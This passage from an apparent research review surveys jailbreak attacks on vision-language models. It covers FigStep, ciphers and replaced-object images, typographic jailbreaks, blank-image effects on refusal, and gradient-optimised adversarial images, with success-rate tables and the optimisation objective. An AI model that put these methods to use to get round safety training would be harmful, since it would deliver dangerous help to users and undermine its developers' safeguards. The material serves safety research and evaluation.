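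Wang and colleagues tested every combination, so their raw data could already show whether the structured and system-role framings lose more of their effect in images than storytelling does. Measuring the gain from policy framing itself would take new tests that compare a policy-style template with an unframed version of each request.

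## The same request as text and as a picture

Several research teams have sent models the same harmful requests as text and as images. None used a policy file, so their results cannot show what policy framing adds. They do show whether a plain request or an existing text jailbreak still works as an image, which differs sharply between models.

### FigStep and later models

In *FigStep* (2023), Gong, Ran and colleagues reworded forbidden questions, turned them into images of text, and sent each image to models with a harmless-looking typed message. The 500 test questions covered ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restricted. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models, substantially more often than typed questions did.

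The six models were early adapter-based VLMs. Developers had trained only the projector in the three versions of MiniGPT-4. Gong and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to understand words in pictures without learning to refuse harmful requests written that way, which is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues describe.

However, FigStep also rewords the question and gives the model a task to complete, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an image. Gong and colleagues report that putting only the harmful word into an image was not enough if the underlying language model had strict safety training. The wording probably contributed to the 82.5%.

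FigStep is a jailbreak and not a prompt injection, because its typed message asks the model to carry out what the image contains.

The attack's success rate varies widely among later models. Azulay and colleagues repeated it on six of them, using HarmBench requests and five attempts per request. It succeeded on 49.1% of requests for Qwen3-VL-235B and 45.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on only 10% to 11% for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B, and on 3.8% for GPT-5.2. The requests and judges differed from those used in 2023, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Not every newer model improved. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues measured success rates of 81.2% on LLaVA-CoT and 69.8% on R1-OneVision, two open reasoning models.

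These reruns show how well an attack delivered as a picture works on newer models. They don't show whether the picture helps, because that requires testing a text version in the same experiment.

### Four disguises on six models

Azulay and colleagues built their main experiments around text and picture versions of the same requests. Their four visual attacks hide a request in a cipher made of symbols, a scene where a harmless object replaces a harmful one, a sign or book cover where a harmless word replaces a harmful one, or a picture riddle. In the text versions, the cipher uses nonsense words instead of symbols, the riddle is written in words, and the two replacement attacks share one set of altered sentences.

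All three judge models agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations, and only 3.8% of the disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. The table gives success rates in percent, with the text version first and the image version second. Most of the rates are for up to five attempts per request, but a riddle attack counts as successful if any combination of the prepared riddles worked.

| Model | Cipher | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
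|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 → 40.9 | 8.1 → 4.1 | 8.1 → 12.9 | 39.6 → 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 16.9 → 11.5 | 16.9 → 14.4 | 24.5 → 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 32.8 | 67.9 → 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 → 14.5 | 19.0 → 45.6 | 19.0 → 48.6 | no text result → 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 → 86.2 | 29.5 → 35.6 | 29.5 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 → 87.4 | 39.0 → 41.1 | 39.0 → 58.1 | 62.3 → 38.4 |

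The cipher attack has the most closely matched text and image versions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 shows by far the largest difference between them. All the cipher percentages correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 159. If that was the size of the test set, the image version succeeded on 48 more requests than the text version for Claude Haiku 4.5, four more for GPT-5.2, and one fewer for both Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A difference of four requests or fewer could easily be chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the order reverses with a single attempt, where the image version scored 8.2% and the text version 7.5%.

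Azulay and colleagues call the incomplete carry-over of safety training from text to images a "cross-modality alignment gap" and describe the failure as systematic and broadly reproducible. A few clear cases are enough to support the claim that a gap exists. These include the cipher result for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two replacement results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the image versions succeeded more than twice as often as the text version. But the table does not support the claim that the gap is systematic. The image version did better in 11 of the 23 pairs and worse in 12, including the riddle pairs for all five models with both text and image results.

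Low success rates for images do not prove that the models were safer with images, because the models misinterpreted picture riddles more often than written ones. High success rates can also make the gap between formats look smaller. On Gemini 3 Flash, the image cipher's success rate was 15.8 percentage points higher than the text cipher's with one attempt, but only 8.2 points higher with five, because the text cipher's rate was by then near the maximum.

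In the replacement attacks, a scene may reveal more or less about the missing object than a few sentences do, so a difference in success could come from the strength of the clues rather than from the medium. The replacement attacks are therefore weaker evidence about the medium's effect than the cipher is.

In their conference lay summary, Azulay and colleagues write that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 89% of the text ciphers. But that figure includes every request for which none of the five text attempts got full compliance, even if the model misunderstood the request or answered it partially. Some of the gap on Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore come from the model decoding symbols more reliably than nonsense words.

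Azulay and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model. They measured a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. In the later layers, this pattern was much weaker for images with a replaced object than for images that showed the harmful object openly. In another test, they asked the model to name the replaced object in one word and examined how it ranked words at each layer. Words for the dangerous object ranked high in the middle layers, and the word for the harmless object recovered only at the end.

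The model thus seems to work out the hidden object from its surroundings, perhaps too late to trigger a refusal. Azulay and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared one kind of image with another, so their results cannot explain why an image would succeed more often than text. It is also unclear whether Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights are not public, works the same way.

### Plain requests and blank images

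Disguises make these results hard to interpret because a model has to solve a puzzle before it can comply or refuse. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 472 undisguised harmful requests, varying the typed message and the image separately. The table shows the percentage of requests the models refused in three conditions that together compare text with images. In the last column, the harmful words appeared only in the image, and the typed message was a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image.

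| Model | Typed, no image | Typed, with a blank image | Harmful text only in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 |
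| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 |

Eight of the ten models refused less often when the request was in the picture than when a user typed it without an image. The other two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B, refused slightly more often. The average refusal rate fell from 92.6% to 87.5%, a much smaller drop than FigStep produced in 2023. Even this drop may overstate the weakness, because the judge model sorted answers only into refusals and compliance, so an answer from a model that had misread the picture would count as compliance.

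Li and colleagues also searched each model for individual neurons that drive refusal, replacing a neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and checking whether refusal became less likely. For typed requests, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, fewer than one in 10,000. Suppressing these neurons together reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful photographs and other harmful scenes, the same search found zero to nine neurons.

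Models seem to treat a picture of words more like typed text than like a picture of a scene. With the neutral typed message, the models refused 61.7% to 100% of images containing harmful text, compared with 10.4% to 93.4% of images showing harmful scenes. Li and colleagues suggest that reading harmful words in an image reactivates the refusal mechanism a model uses for text. If so, refusal training would apply to a pictured policy much as it does to a typed one, at least in models that read images of text well. That would undercut the explanation in *FigStep* for these models, though it may have been right for those of 2023.

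The middle column of the table shows the effect of adding a blank image to a typed request, which most comparisons of text and images ignore. On Qwen3-VL-2B, it raised refusals from 85.6% to 95.6%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on 17 open models in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They ran five of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 22 settings in total. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, each with and without a plain white image.

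Using both sets lets them separate a general change in caution from a change in the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused, the model's refusal threshold is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. A higher c means that the model refuses less. When MiMo-VL-7B-RL ran without reasoning, the white image lowered H from 93.9% to 69.6% and F from 43.6% to 20.2%, which raises c from about −0.69 to 0.16. The model became more permissive towards both kinds of request.

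The white image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more permissive in seven. Ordinary photographs moved it in much the same way, while typed filler of the same length as the image mostly did not. The presence of an image therefore seems to matter more than its content or the extra length of the input.

In the blank-image study, Zhang and colleagues say their results contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the typed text and not on the image. But the two findings could both be true if the text determines most refusals and the image affects the borderline ones. Li and colleagues used requests so plainly harmful that half of their models refused more than 90% of them whatever the image, which left little room to detect a shift.

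A fair test should therefore compare a request shown as a picture with the same request typed beside a blank image. In the data from Li and colleagues, this control widens the drop on Qwen3-VL-2B from 13.3 to 23.3 percentage points and narrows the drop on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking from 17.5 to 10.1. Qwen3-VL-2B is more vulnerable to pictured words than a comparison with typed text alone suggests, because adding a blank image makes it stricter.

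### A safety reminder for typed and pictured requests

Operators often rely on written rules to restrain a model, so it matters whether those rules apply equally to text and images. Yousaf and colleagues tested this while developing a training method meant to improve safety while limiting over-refusal. They began FigStep requests with a short reminder that the prompt or image was harmful and that the model should refuse.

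On LLaVA-CoT, the reminder cut the success rate of typed requests from 55.6% to 0%, but it cut the rate for the same requests as images only from 70.1% to 51.5%. The gap between the two versions was 14.5 percentage points without the reminder and 51.5 with it, so most of the final gap comes from the reminder working less well on images.

Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions also differ in how the model reasons. LLaVA-CoT received no image with the typed requests, and without an image it does not use its multimodal reasoning mode. Some of the 51.5 points could therefore be due to the reasoning mode rather than to where the request appears.

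Yousaf and colleagues repeated the test with the reminder on two other reasoning models, using 100 requests. R1-OneVision complied with 25.3% of typed requests and 39.2% of pictured ones, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL complied with 2.0% and 21.0%. All three models complied more often with pictured requests, so a quirk of LLaVA-CoT is less likely to explain the whole result.

But MiMo-VL-7B-RL is also the model that became more permissive with a white image. In the blank-image study, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 24 percentage points without reasoning and 20 points with reasoning, about as much as the 19-point gap here. If MiMo also received its typed requests without an image, the presence of an image alone could account for much of that gap. The note about the missing image is only about LLaVA-CoT, so it's unclear whether the other two models received an image with their typed requests.

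Rewording the reminder helped only partly. Yousaf and colleagues tried five other versions on requests presented as images, including one that told the model to treat words in an image as if the user had typed them. Even with the best version for each model, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time on R1-OneVision and 25.2% on LLaVA-CoT. An operator who tests a rule on these models only with typed requests would therefore overestimate the protection it gives.

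### Text jailbreaks turned into pictures

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, come closer to the question about policy-based jailbreaks because they started from prompts that were already jailbreaks. The researchers, who work at Cisco, sent each of 1,000 prompts from a public test set to four models, both as text and as black letters on a white image. They reached the three commercial models through a cloud service with its additional safety filters switched off, so the results reflect the models' own refusals.

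The paper calls these attacks typographic prompt injection, since an AI agent could come across such text on a web page or in a document. But the experiment was a jailbreak test, because the user's typed message told the model to follow the instructions in the image, and those instructions asked for harmful help.

The table again shows success rates in percent, first for text and then for images. GCG prompts contain character strings that a computer search has tuned to a model's tokens. TAP and GPTFuzz are automated tools that write and revise prompts.

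| Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6 → 7.7 | 46.6 → 16.4 | 85.0 → 73.8 | 48.9 → 48.2 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 10.1 → 2.2 | 42.8 → 21.0 | 82.8 → 73.7 | 39.3 → 37.5 |
| GCG | 76.4 → 4.9 | 59.4 → 11.4 | 95.6 → 74.7 | 71.6 → 72.9 |
| TAP | 71.2 → 38.4 | 51.2 → 19.2 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 58.4 → 56.8 |
| GPTFuzz | 50.0 → 0.0 | 24.2 → 12.9 | 67.7 → 58.1 | 33.9 → 38.7 |

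Jailbreaks were much less effective as pictures than as text on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, somewhat less effective on Mistral Large 3, and about equally effective on Qwen3-VL-4B. Small differences mean little here, because Balakrishnan and colleagues report both 48.2% and 43.4% as the success rate for Qwen3-VL-4B on unaltered images with letters of the same size. They also used a lenient judge, which counted an answer as a success if it contained any information that could help someone with harmful intent, even alongside a warning.

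The effect of showing a jailbreak as a picture seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the type of jailbreak. GCG prompts fell from 76.4% to 4.9% on GPT-4o but lost nothing on Qwen3-VL-4B. The fall on GPT-4o could be because a picture gives the model pixels instead of the exact tokens that the GCG search had tuned, but that wouldn't explain the result on Qwen3-VL-4B. On GPT-4o, GPTFuzz prompts also fell, from 50% to zero, though they don't depend on exact tokens in the same way.

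The row of jailbreak prompts is the most informative for policy-based jailbreaks, since those prompts are mostly readable text. It suggests that a policy shown as an image would lose much of its effect on models like GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and keep most of it on models like Qwen3-VL-4B. That inference is limited because the researchers did not test the same requests without the jailbreak, so the drop could reflect stricter treatment of any harmful request in an image. They also excluded prompts too long to fit on the image in large type, and a full policy template could well be one of them.

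### Legibility and embedding distance

To see how legibility affects success, Balakrishnan and colleagues varied the letter height from 6 to 28 pixels on images 1,024 pixels wide. At 6 pixels, the success rate was between 0.3% and 23.9%, depending on the model. It rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. Heavy blur cut the success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral Large 3. Rotating the image by 30 degrees halved the rate on Mistral Large 3 but made no difference on GPT-4o.

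The levelling-off helps to explain the gap on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If these models had failed because the letters were hard to read, larger letters should have helped, but GPT-4o's success rate was 6.4% at 10 pixels and 5.7% at 28. In a blog post on the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues attribute the gap to stronger safety filtering for images. Another possibility is that these models more often treat words in an image as something to describe. The judge would score either outcome as a failure.

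The researchers also looked for a simple measure that would predict whether a pictured attack works. They used embedding models, which convert text and images into vectors in a shared space, and scaled the vector u for each image and the vector v for its text to length one. The distance between them is

d = ‖u − v‖

and it ranges from 0, when the vectors point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. Across the twelve letter sizes, success fell as distance rose, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the target model and the embedding model (−1 would be a perfect straight line).

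Much of this correlation probably reflects the difference between unreadable and readable text. With one embedding model, the distance kept falling, from 1.155 at 12 pixels to 1.090 at 28, but the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, from 18.8% to 18.0%. The distance also can't predict which model will comply, because all four received the same images. At 28 pixels, 5.7% of the images succeeded on GPT-4o and 74.5% on Mistral Large 3. The distance is also a poor predictor of which types of jailbreak work best. Images of GPTFuzz prompts were closer to their text than images of TAP prompts were, but they never succeeded on GPT-4o, while the TAP images succeeded 38.4% of the time.

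The follow-up paper *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) states that the link between embedding distance and attack success depends on whether the model can read the text and whether it refuses. These two factors make up the attack success rate. Embedding distance is a fair proxy for readability but a poor one for refusal.

### Hidden instructions and newer models

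A high success rate for instructions in images can also have little to do with refusal. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed commands in everyday photographs, in lettering that people would hardly notice, and GPT-4-turbo obeyed up to 64% of the time. With clear lettering, the rate was 73% to 100%, depending on the wording. The commands asked the model to output a fixed harmless phrase instead of describing the photograph, so it had nothing to refuse. The researchers also sent each photograph without a typed message, so the command didn't have to compete with a user's request. The experiment shows that GPT-4-turbo followed written instructions in images, as it would have to for a pictured policy to work, but not that such instructions could override its safety training.

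Newer releases have overtaken most of the commercial models in these experiments. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, several generations after GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), an Anthropic announcement from the same month, describes models well beyond Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, with improved vision. Alibaba has followed Qwen3-VL with Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Better vision could help models read pictured attacks, but additional safety training could help them refuse, so the older results don't show whether newer models are more or less vulnerable.

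System cards, in which developers describe a model's safety tests, suggest that image inputs now get separate attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a heading for vision in its chapter on model safety, apart from the sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. But measuring a gap between text and images requires matching scores for both, which a score for images alone or for prompt injection in general doesn't provide. No public test appears to compare typed and pictured versions of the same harmful requests on GPT-6.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

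## Whether layout and visual structure matter

Boxes, columns, arrows and blank space in a picture might affect a model even when the words stay the same. Tags and labelled settings may do the same in a typed policy file. Researchers have tested several kinds of visual structure, but not a policy file, and most of the effects they found have more than one possible cause.

### Lettering, flowcharts and tables

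Changes in style that leave the text readable seem to matter little. Balakrishnan and colleagues inverted the colours of their text images, greyed the background or halved the contrast, and the attack success rate changed by no more than 3.1 percentage points on any model. Rotation had a larger effect, probably because it makes text harder to read. Turning the image by 30 degrees cut the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18.0% to 8.3%, about the same proportional drop as on Mistral Large 3, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation. Li and colleagues used standard, handwritten and poster-style lettering, but their main table has a single column for pictured text, so it can't be used to compare the styles.

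Flowcharts and tables organise the content itself, which makes them more like a policy file. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 86 teams tried to jailbreak VLMs with pairs of images and typed messages. Teams commonly used flowcharts and other structured diagrams, and the organisers suggest that these exploit models' bias towards step-by-step reasoning and structured output. In the second round, the winning team's average success rate over three models was 93.6%.

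That figure is weak evidence about the effect of diagrams alone. The judge scored each image together with its typed message, and the winning team also used role-play and other text techniques. Two of the three targets were small open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, which are now several generations old.

### Complexity, relatedness or the presence of an image

*Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (2025) attributes the success of its attack to the complexity of the pictures in a composite image rather than their content. It suggests that varied pictures give the model more to process, which distracts it from judging the request. If so, a crowded form with many sections might weaken refusals regardless of its wording.

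A rival explanation is that pictures help an attack when their content relates to the request. The VisCo attack relies on this, using an image to build a context in which the request seems to belong. Earlier evidence for this explanation is hard to interpret. MM-SafetyBench (2024) pairs harmful requests with relevant pictures, but Chen and colleagues point out that those pictures also vary in visual density and origin. HADES (2024) reported a rate of harmful responses 20 to 40 percentage points higher after adding harmful content to images, but it also changed the typed request.

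Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank image can change how strict a model is. They also varied the size and number of blank images. In the 15 model settings with a clear effect, none of the 54 variations reversed its direction, so a model that became stricter with one blank image also became stricter with a small one or with four. The amount of image input clearly changed the strength of the effect in six settings.

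### Four attack families on five models

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen and colleagues examined complexity and relatedness using four published attack families: FigStep, VisCo, MML (which disguises the pictured text) and CS-DJ (which places text in a grid of unrelated pictures). They sent 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models and counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.5 on StrongREJECT. The table shows success rates in percent, with one answer per request.

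| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request alone | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Typed request with an unrelated photograph | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| FigStep | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
| MML, first version | 81 | 2 | 90 | 96 | 78 |
| MML, second version | 83 | 0 | 41 | 95 | 39 |
| CS-DJ | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 | 84 |
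| VisCo | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 | 67 |

On GPT-4o, the harmful request succeeded 1.3% of the time when typed alone, never when typed alongside an unrelated photograph, and 28.4% of the time with the CS-DJ attack. The attack moved the request into the image and put harmless text in the typed message, whereas the photograph condition left the request in the typed message. The rise to 28.4% is therefore the effect of the whole attack and can't all be credited to the grid or the pictures.

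No visual form worked best everywhere. The first version of MML succeeded on 81% of requests for GPT-4o and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while CS-DJ was the only attack to exceed 3% on Claude. FigStep ranged from 0% on GPT-4o to 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The zero is not a product of the scoring threshold, because the highest score among the 312 answers that GPT-4o gave was 0.011. (OpenAI's moderation system blocked the remaining request.)

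### Assigning an effect to one property

The four families differ from each other in too many ways for the table to show why one works better. Chen and colleagues therefore also built pairs of images that kept the harmful instruction identical, and measured each image before showing it to a model. They recorded the number of tiles, where the pictures came from, the size of the compressed file, and the image's similarity to the request according to CLIP, an embedding model. They also calculated pixel entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

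H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. For one colour channel, H is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 8 if all 256 levels are equally common.

Chen and colleagues attribute a change in success to a property only if no other measured property changed. This rule is demanding, but it cannot exclude a cause that nobody measured. They acknowledge choosing it after collecting the data, so it doesn't give the protection of a rule fixed in advance. For the main comparisons, they averaged three answers per request and corrected for running 13 tests. Five differences remained statistically significant, but only one met the rule.

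One experiment supports the idea that images help a jailbreak more when they relate to the request. Researchers built a grid in the style of the CS-DJ attack, surrounding each request with generated scenes that matched it, then swapped the scenes so that each request got those made for another. The success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 23.2% to 11.3%, although entropy, file size, the number of tiles and the source of the pictures stayed practically the same.

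Most of the swapped scenes showed a different category of harm from the request, so they might have triggered refusals of their own. A clash between categories is an unlikely explanation, because swapping only within a category still lowered attack success by 8.9 points. But the swapped scenes were still harmful, and in a keyword count, 63.6% of answers looked like refusals with swapped scenes, compared with 49.5% with matching scenes and 43.8% with ordinary, unrelated photographs. This suggests that off-topic harmful scenes may provoke refusals, in addition to any help that matching scenes give the attacker. However, attack success was also 9.3 points lower with the photographs than with matching scenes, and harmful surroundings cannot explain that difference. Chen and colleagues did not test harmless generated scenes, which would help to separate the two effects.

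The result holds only for Qwen3-VL-8B. Swapping the scenes lowered success by 2 to 6 points on GPT-4o, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but none of these drops was statistically significant. The tests could reliably detect only effects of about 6 to 10 points, so a smaller effect on these models remains possible. In a supplementary test on InternVL3.5-8B, the success rate was almost the same with matching scenes (56.6%) as with swapped ones (55.0%).

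The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are unusable for this comparison. Anthropic's service returned an error or an empty answer for 41.5% of the images with matching scenes, 1.0% of those with swapped scenes, and all 313 of those with random noise in the surrounding tiles. These failures count as unsuccessful attacks even though the model itself never refused. The logs do not show why the service intercepted the images.

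Even on Qwen3-VL-8B, the finding did not quite replicate. On 119 requests from a second test set, the success rate fell from 34% to 28%. This is in the same direction as the original result, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 13 percentage points.

### Tiles, regions and blank panels

The evidence that complexity matters is much weaker than it first looked. When Chen and colleagues increased a composite image from one tile to four and then twelve, the success rate rose from 0.3% to 4.8% and then 30.7% on GPT-4o, and from 16.0% to 19.5% and then 61.7% on Gemma-3-4B. But the tiles containing the text of the request came last in the sequence and appeared only in the twelve-tile version, so the experiment also varied whether the request was visible. A second series, which held the overall image size constant, had the same flaw.

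A corrected experiment kept the visible text and the total of twelve tiles the same, and filled nine of the tiles with one, three or nine different pictures. The attack success rate on Gemma-3-4B was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%, respectively. On Qwen3-VL-8B it rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.8% and 22.0%, which is well within the range of chance. Using more distinct pictures had no detectable effect on either model. This counts against the idea that variety distracts a model, but the number of tiles could still matter, since the experiment didn't vary it.

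Two other results fit poorly with the distraction account. On Gemma-3-4B, the success rate was 40.9% when sharp photographs surrounded the text and 57.8% when flat colour did. If visual complexity were the main cause, the photographs should have done better. Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the attention directed at the image went to the text tiles, which made up a quarter of the image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, these tiles received 39% to 47%, and swapping the scenes lowered the success rate but barely changed this share. On Gemma-3-4B, the share stayed near a quarter. The surrounding pictures do not seem to succeed by drawing attention away from the text, at least by this measure.

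The result closest to a pure layout effect comes from a simpler image. Adding three solid-coloured panels beside a tile of text raised success on Gemma-3-4B by 9.5 points, although the panels contained nothing to read or recognise. Under the attribution rule, this result has joint causes, because the panels changed both the number of tiles and how well the image compressed. Something about the arrangement probably mattered, since a small change in file size is unlikely to make a model stop refusing. But in the single-answer runs, adding the panels left success unchanged at 0% on GPT-4o and 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

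### White space and judge error

An unplanned difference in page design changed the success rate more than relatedness did. Chen and colleagues had two versions of the CS-DJ grid, both with photographs from the same collection. One kept white margins around the photographs, and the other resized them to fill their tiles. On Gemma-3-4B, the first succeeded 60% of the time and the second 41%. White pixels made up 84% of the first image and 33% of the second, but the two versions also resized the photographs differently, so the margins may not be the whole cause. Although the comparison used only one answer per request, it shows that details most studies would not report can change a success rate more than the property under study.

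The judge adds further uncertainty. A person labelled 250 answers and agreed with the judge, GPT-4o mini, on 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.594:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 51%. The sample was chosen to include many borderline answers, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher.

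The success rates from a second automated judge typically differed from the first judge's by about 10 percentage points, and by as much as 18 in one condition. Because the disagreement varied between conditions, it would not cancel out when subtracting one rate from another. The relatedness effect of 11.9 points is barely larger than the typical disagreement. However, the second judge's scores showed a larger fall on the same comparison, from 32.3% to 11.5%, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

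### A filter based on image density

If attack images were unusually dense, a filter that needs little compute could catch them before they reached the model. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing tiles from attack images with harmless photographs and other web pictures of the same size. They measured performance as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attack tile scores higher than a random harmless one, so a filter that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

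File size reached an AUC of 0.63 and entropy 0.42. A filter based on file size would have to flag 67% of harmless tiles to catch 80% of attack tiles. Combining the two measures raised the AUC to 0.68, but the filter would have to flag 76% of harmless tiles to catch the same share of attack tiles. These density measures work poorly partly because the attack images mix busy pictures with plain tiles of text, which have low entropy. An image of a policy file would probably be even harder to catch this way, since it would look like any other page of text.

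### From picture grids to policy files

None of these experiments tests policy format. The paired comparisons kept the request the same and changed the tiles around it, but those tiles contained no rules, permissions or claims of authority. Flowcharts and tables are closer to a policy file because they organise the text, but their arrows and columns do not suggest that the operator wrote it.

The chat template is the structure that assigns authority, using tags for each speaker's role. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025) found that changing these roles, or the image's position in the template, exposed weaknesses even though the request stayed the same. Users of deployed products usually can't make such changes because the software wraps their messages in a fixed template, so these results are poor evidence about a policy that a user sends as a picture.

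Layout is easier to test separately from wording in pictures than in typed text, where removing tags and brackets also changes the tokens. In a picture, an experimenter could keep every word and add only the boxes and headings of an official form. Adding that version to the four-way comparison of plain and policy-framed requests would separate the effect of a policy's look from that of its language. Given the 19-point gap on Gemma-3-4B, the margins and letter size would also have to match, or the effect of a difference in page design could be mistaken for an effect of policy format.

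## Images optimised to break one model's refusals

An adversarial image works through the combined effect of its pixel values on the vectors that the vision encoder produces. Unlike a typographic image, it does not need to contain readable text. It can look like coloured noise, or like an ordinary photograph with small changes to its pixels.

The harmful request usually stays in plain words in the typed message, where a filter on typed text could still catch it. FigStep puts the request in the picture instead, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* points out that it therefore needs a new picture for every request. By contrast, an attacker can compute a universal adversarial image once and send it with many requests.

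### The objective

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. When a harmful request arrives with an ordinary photograph, a well-trained model makes a refusal likely and a helpful answer unlikely. To make an adversarial image, an attacker chooses some target answers and searches for pixel values that make them more probable:

x* = arg max Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, qᵢ), over all images x in B

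Here x is the image, qᵢ is a typed request and yᵢ is the target answer to it. B is the set of images the attacker allows, which may be every possible image or only those close to a particular photograph. The model's weights stay the same. Because the sum covers several requests, the search tends to find an image that works for many of them.

Attackers often optimise the image to elicit only the opening of an answer. A model writes one token at a time and tends to continue as it has begun, so a compliant opening makes a compliant answer more likely. But a model can produce that opening without giving any real help afterwards.

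The same objective can be applied to harmless answers as well as harmful ones. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) describes an image optimised to make a model safer. The image reduced over-refusal and helped the model resist jailbreak prompts.

### Why gradients suit pixels better than words

An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the target answer more likely. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and pixel values can be changed by small amounts.

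A computer can calculate gradients for typed text too, because the model turns each token into a vector. But the gradient describes the effect of moving that vector slightly, and an attacker who can only type can't make such a small change. Suppose the prompt contains the word "garden" and the gradient indicates that a small shift in its vector would help. The vocabulary probably has no token at that point, and the nearest one may be too far away for the gradient to predict its effect accurately. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but has to run the model on each one to find out whether it helps.

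Text also has no natural measure of a small change, unlike images, which an experimenter can compare pixel by pixel. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024), which presents a method for estimating jailbreak risk, had to map text into a continuous space with a separate encoder before defining the distance between two prompts.

### Complete success with images, little with text

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested text attacks, using two existing search methods to look for strings of up to 30 tokens that would make a language model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had been trained for safety.

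The text attacks may have failed on Vicuna because the model was robust or because the search was weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force. The better method solved only 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so a failed text attack was poor evidence that a model was safe.

They then optimised images against LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all open models to which they had white-box access. The attack succeeded every time, but an output counted as a success if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in it, even if the model then apologised. The 100% rate shows that images could control the models' wording, but it does not measure how often the models would give useful help with a harmful request.

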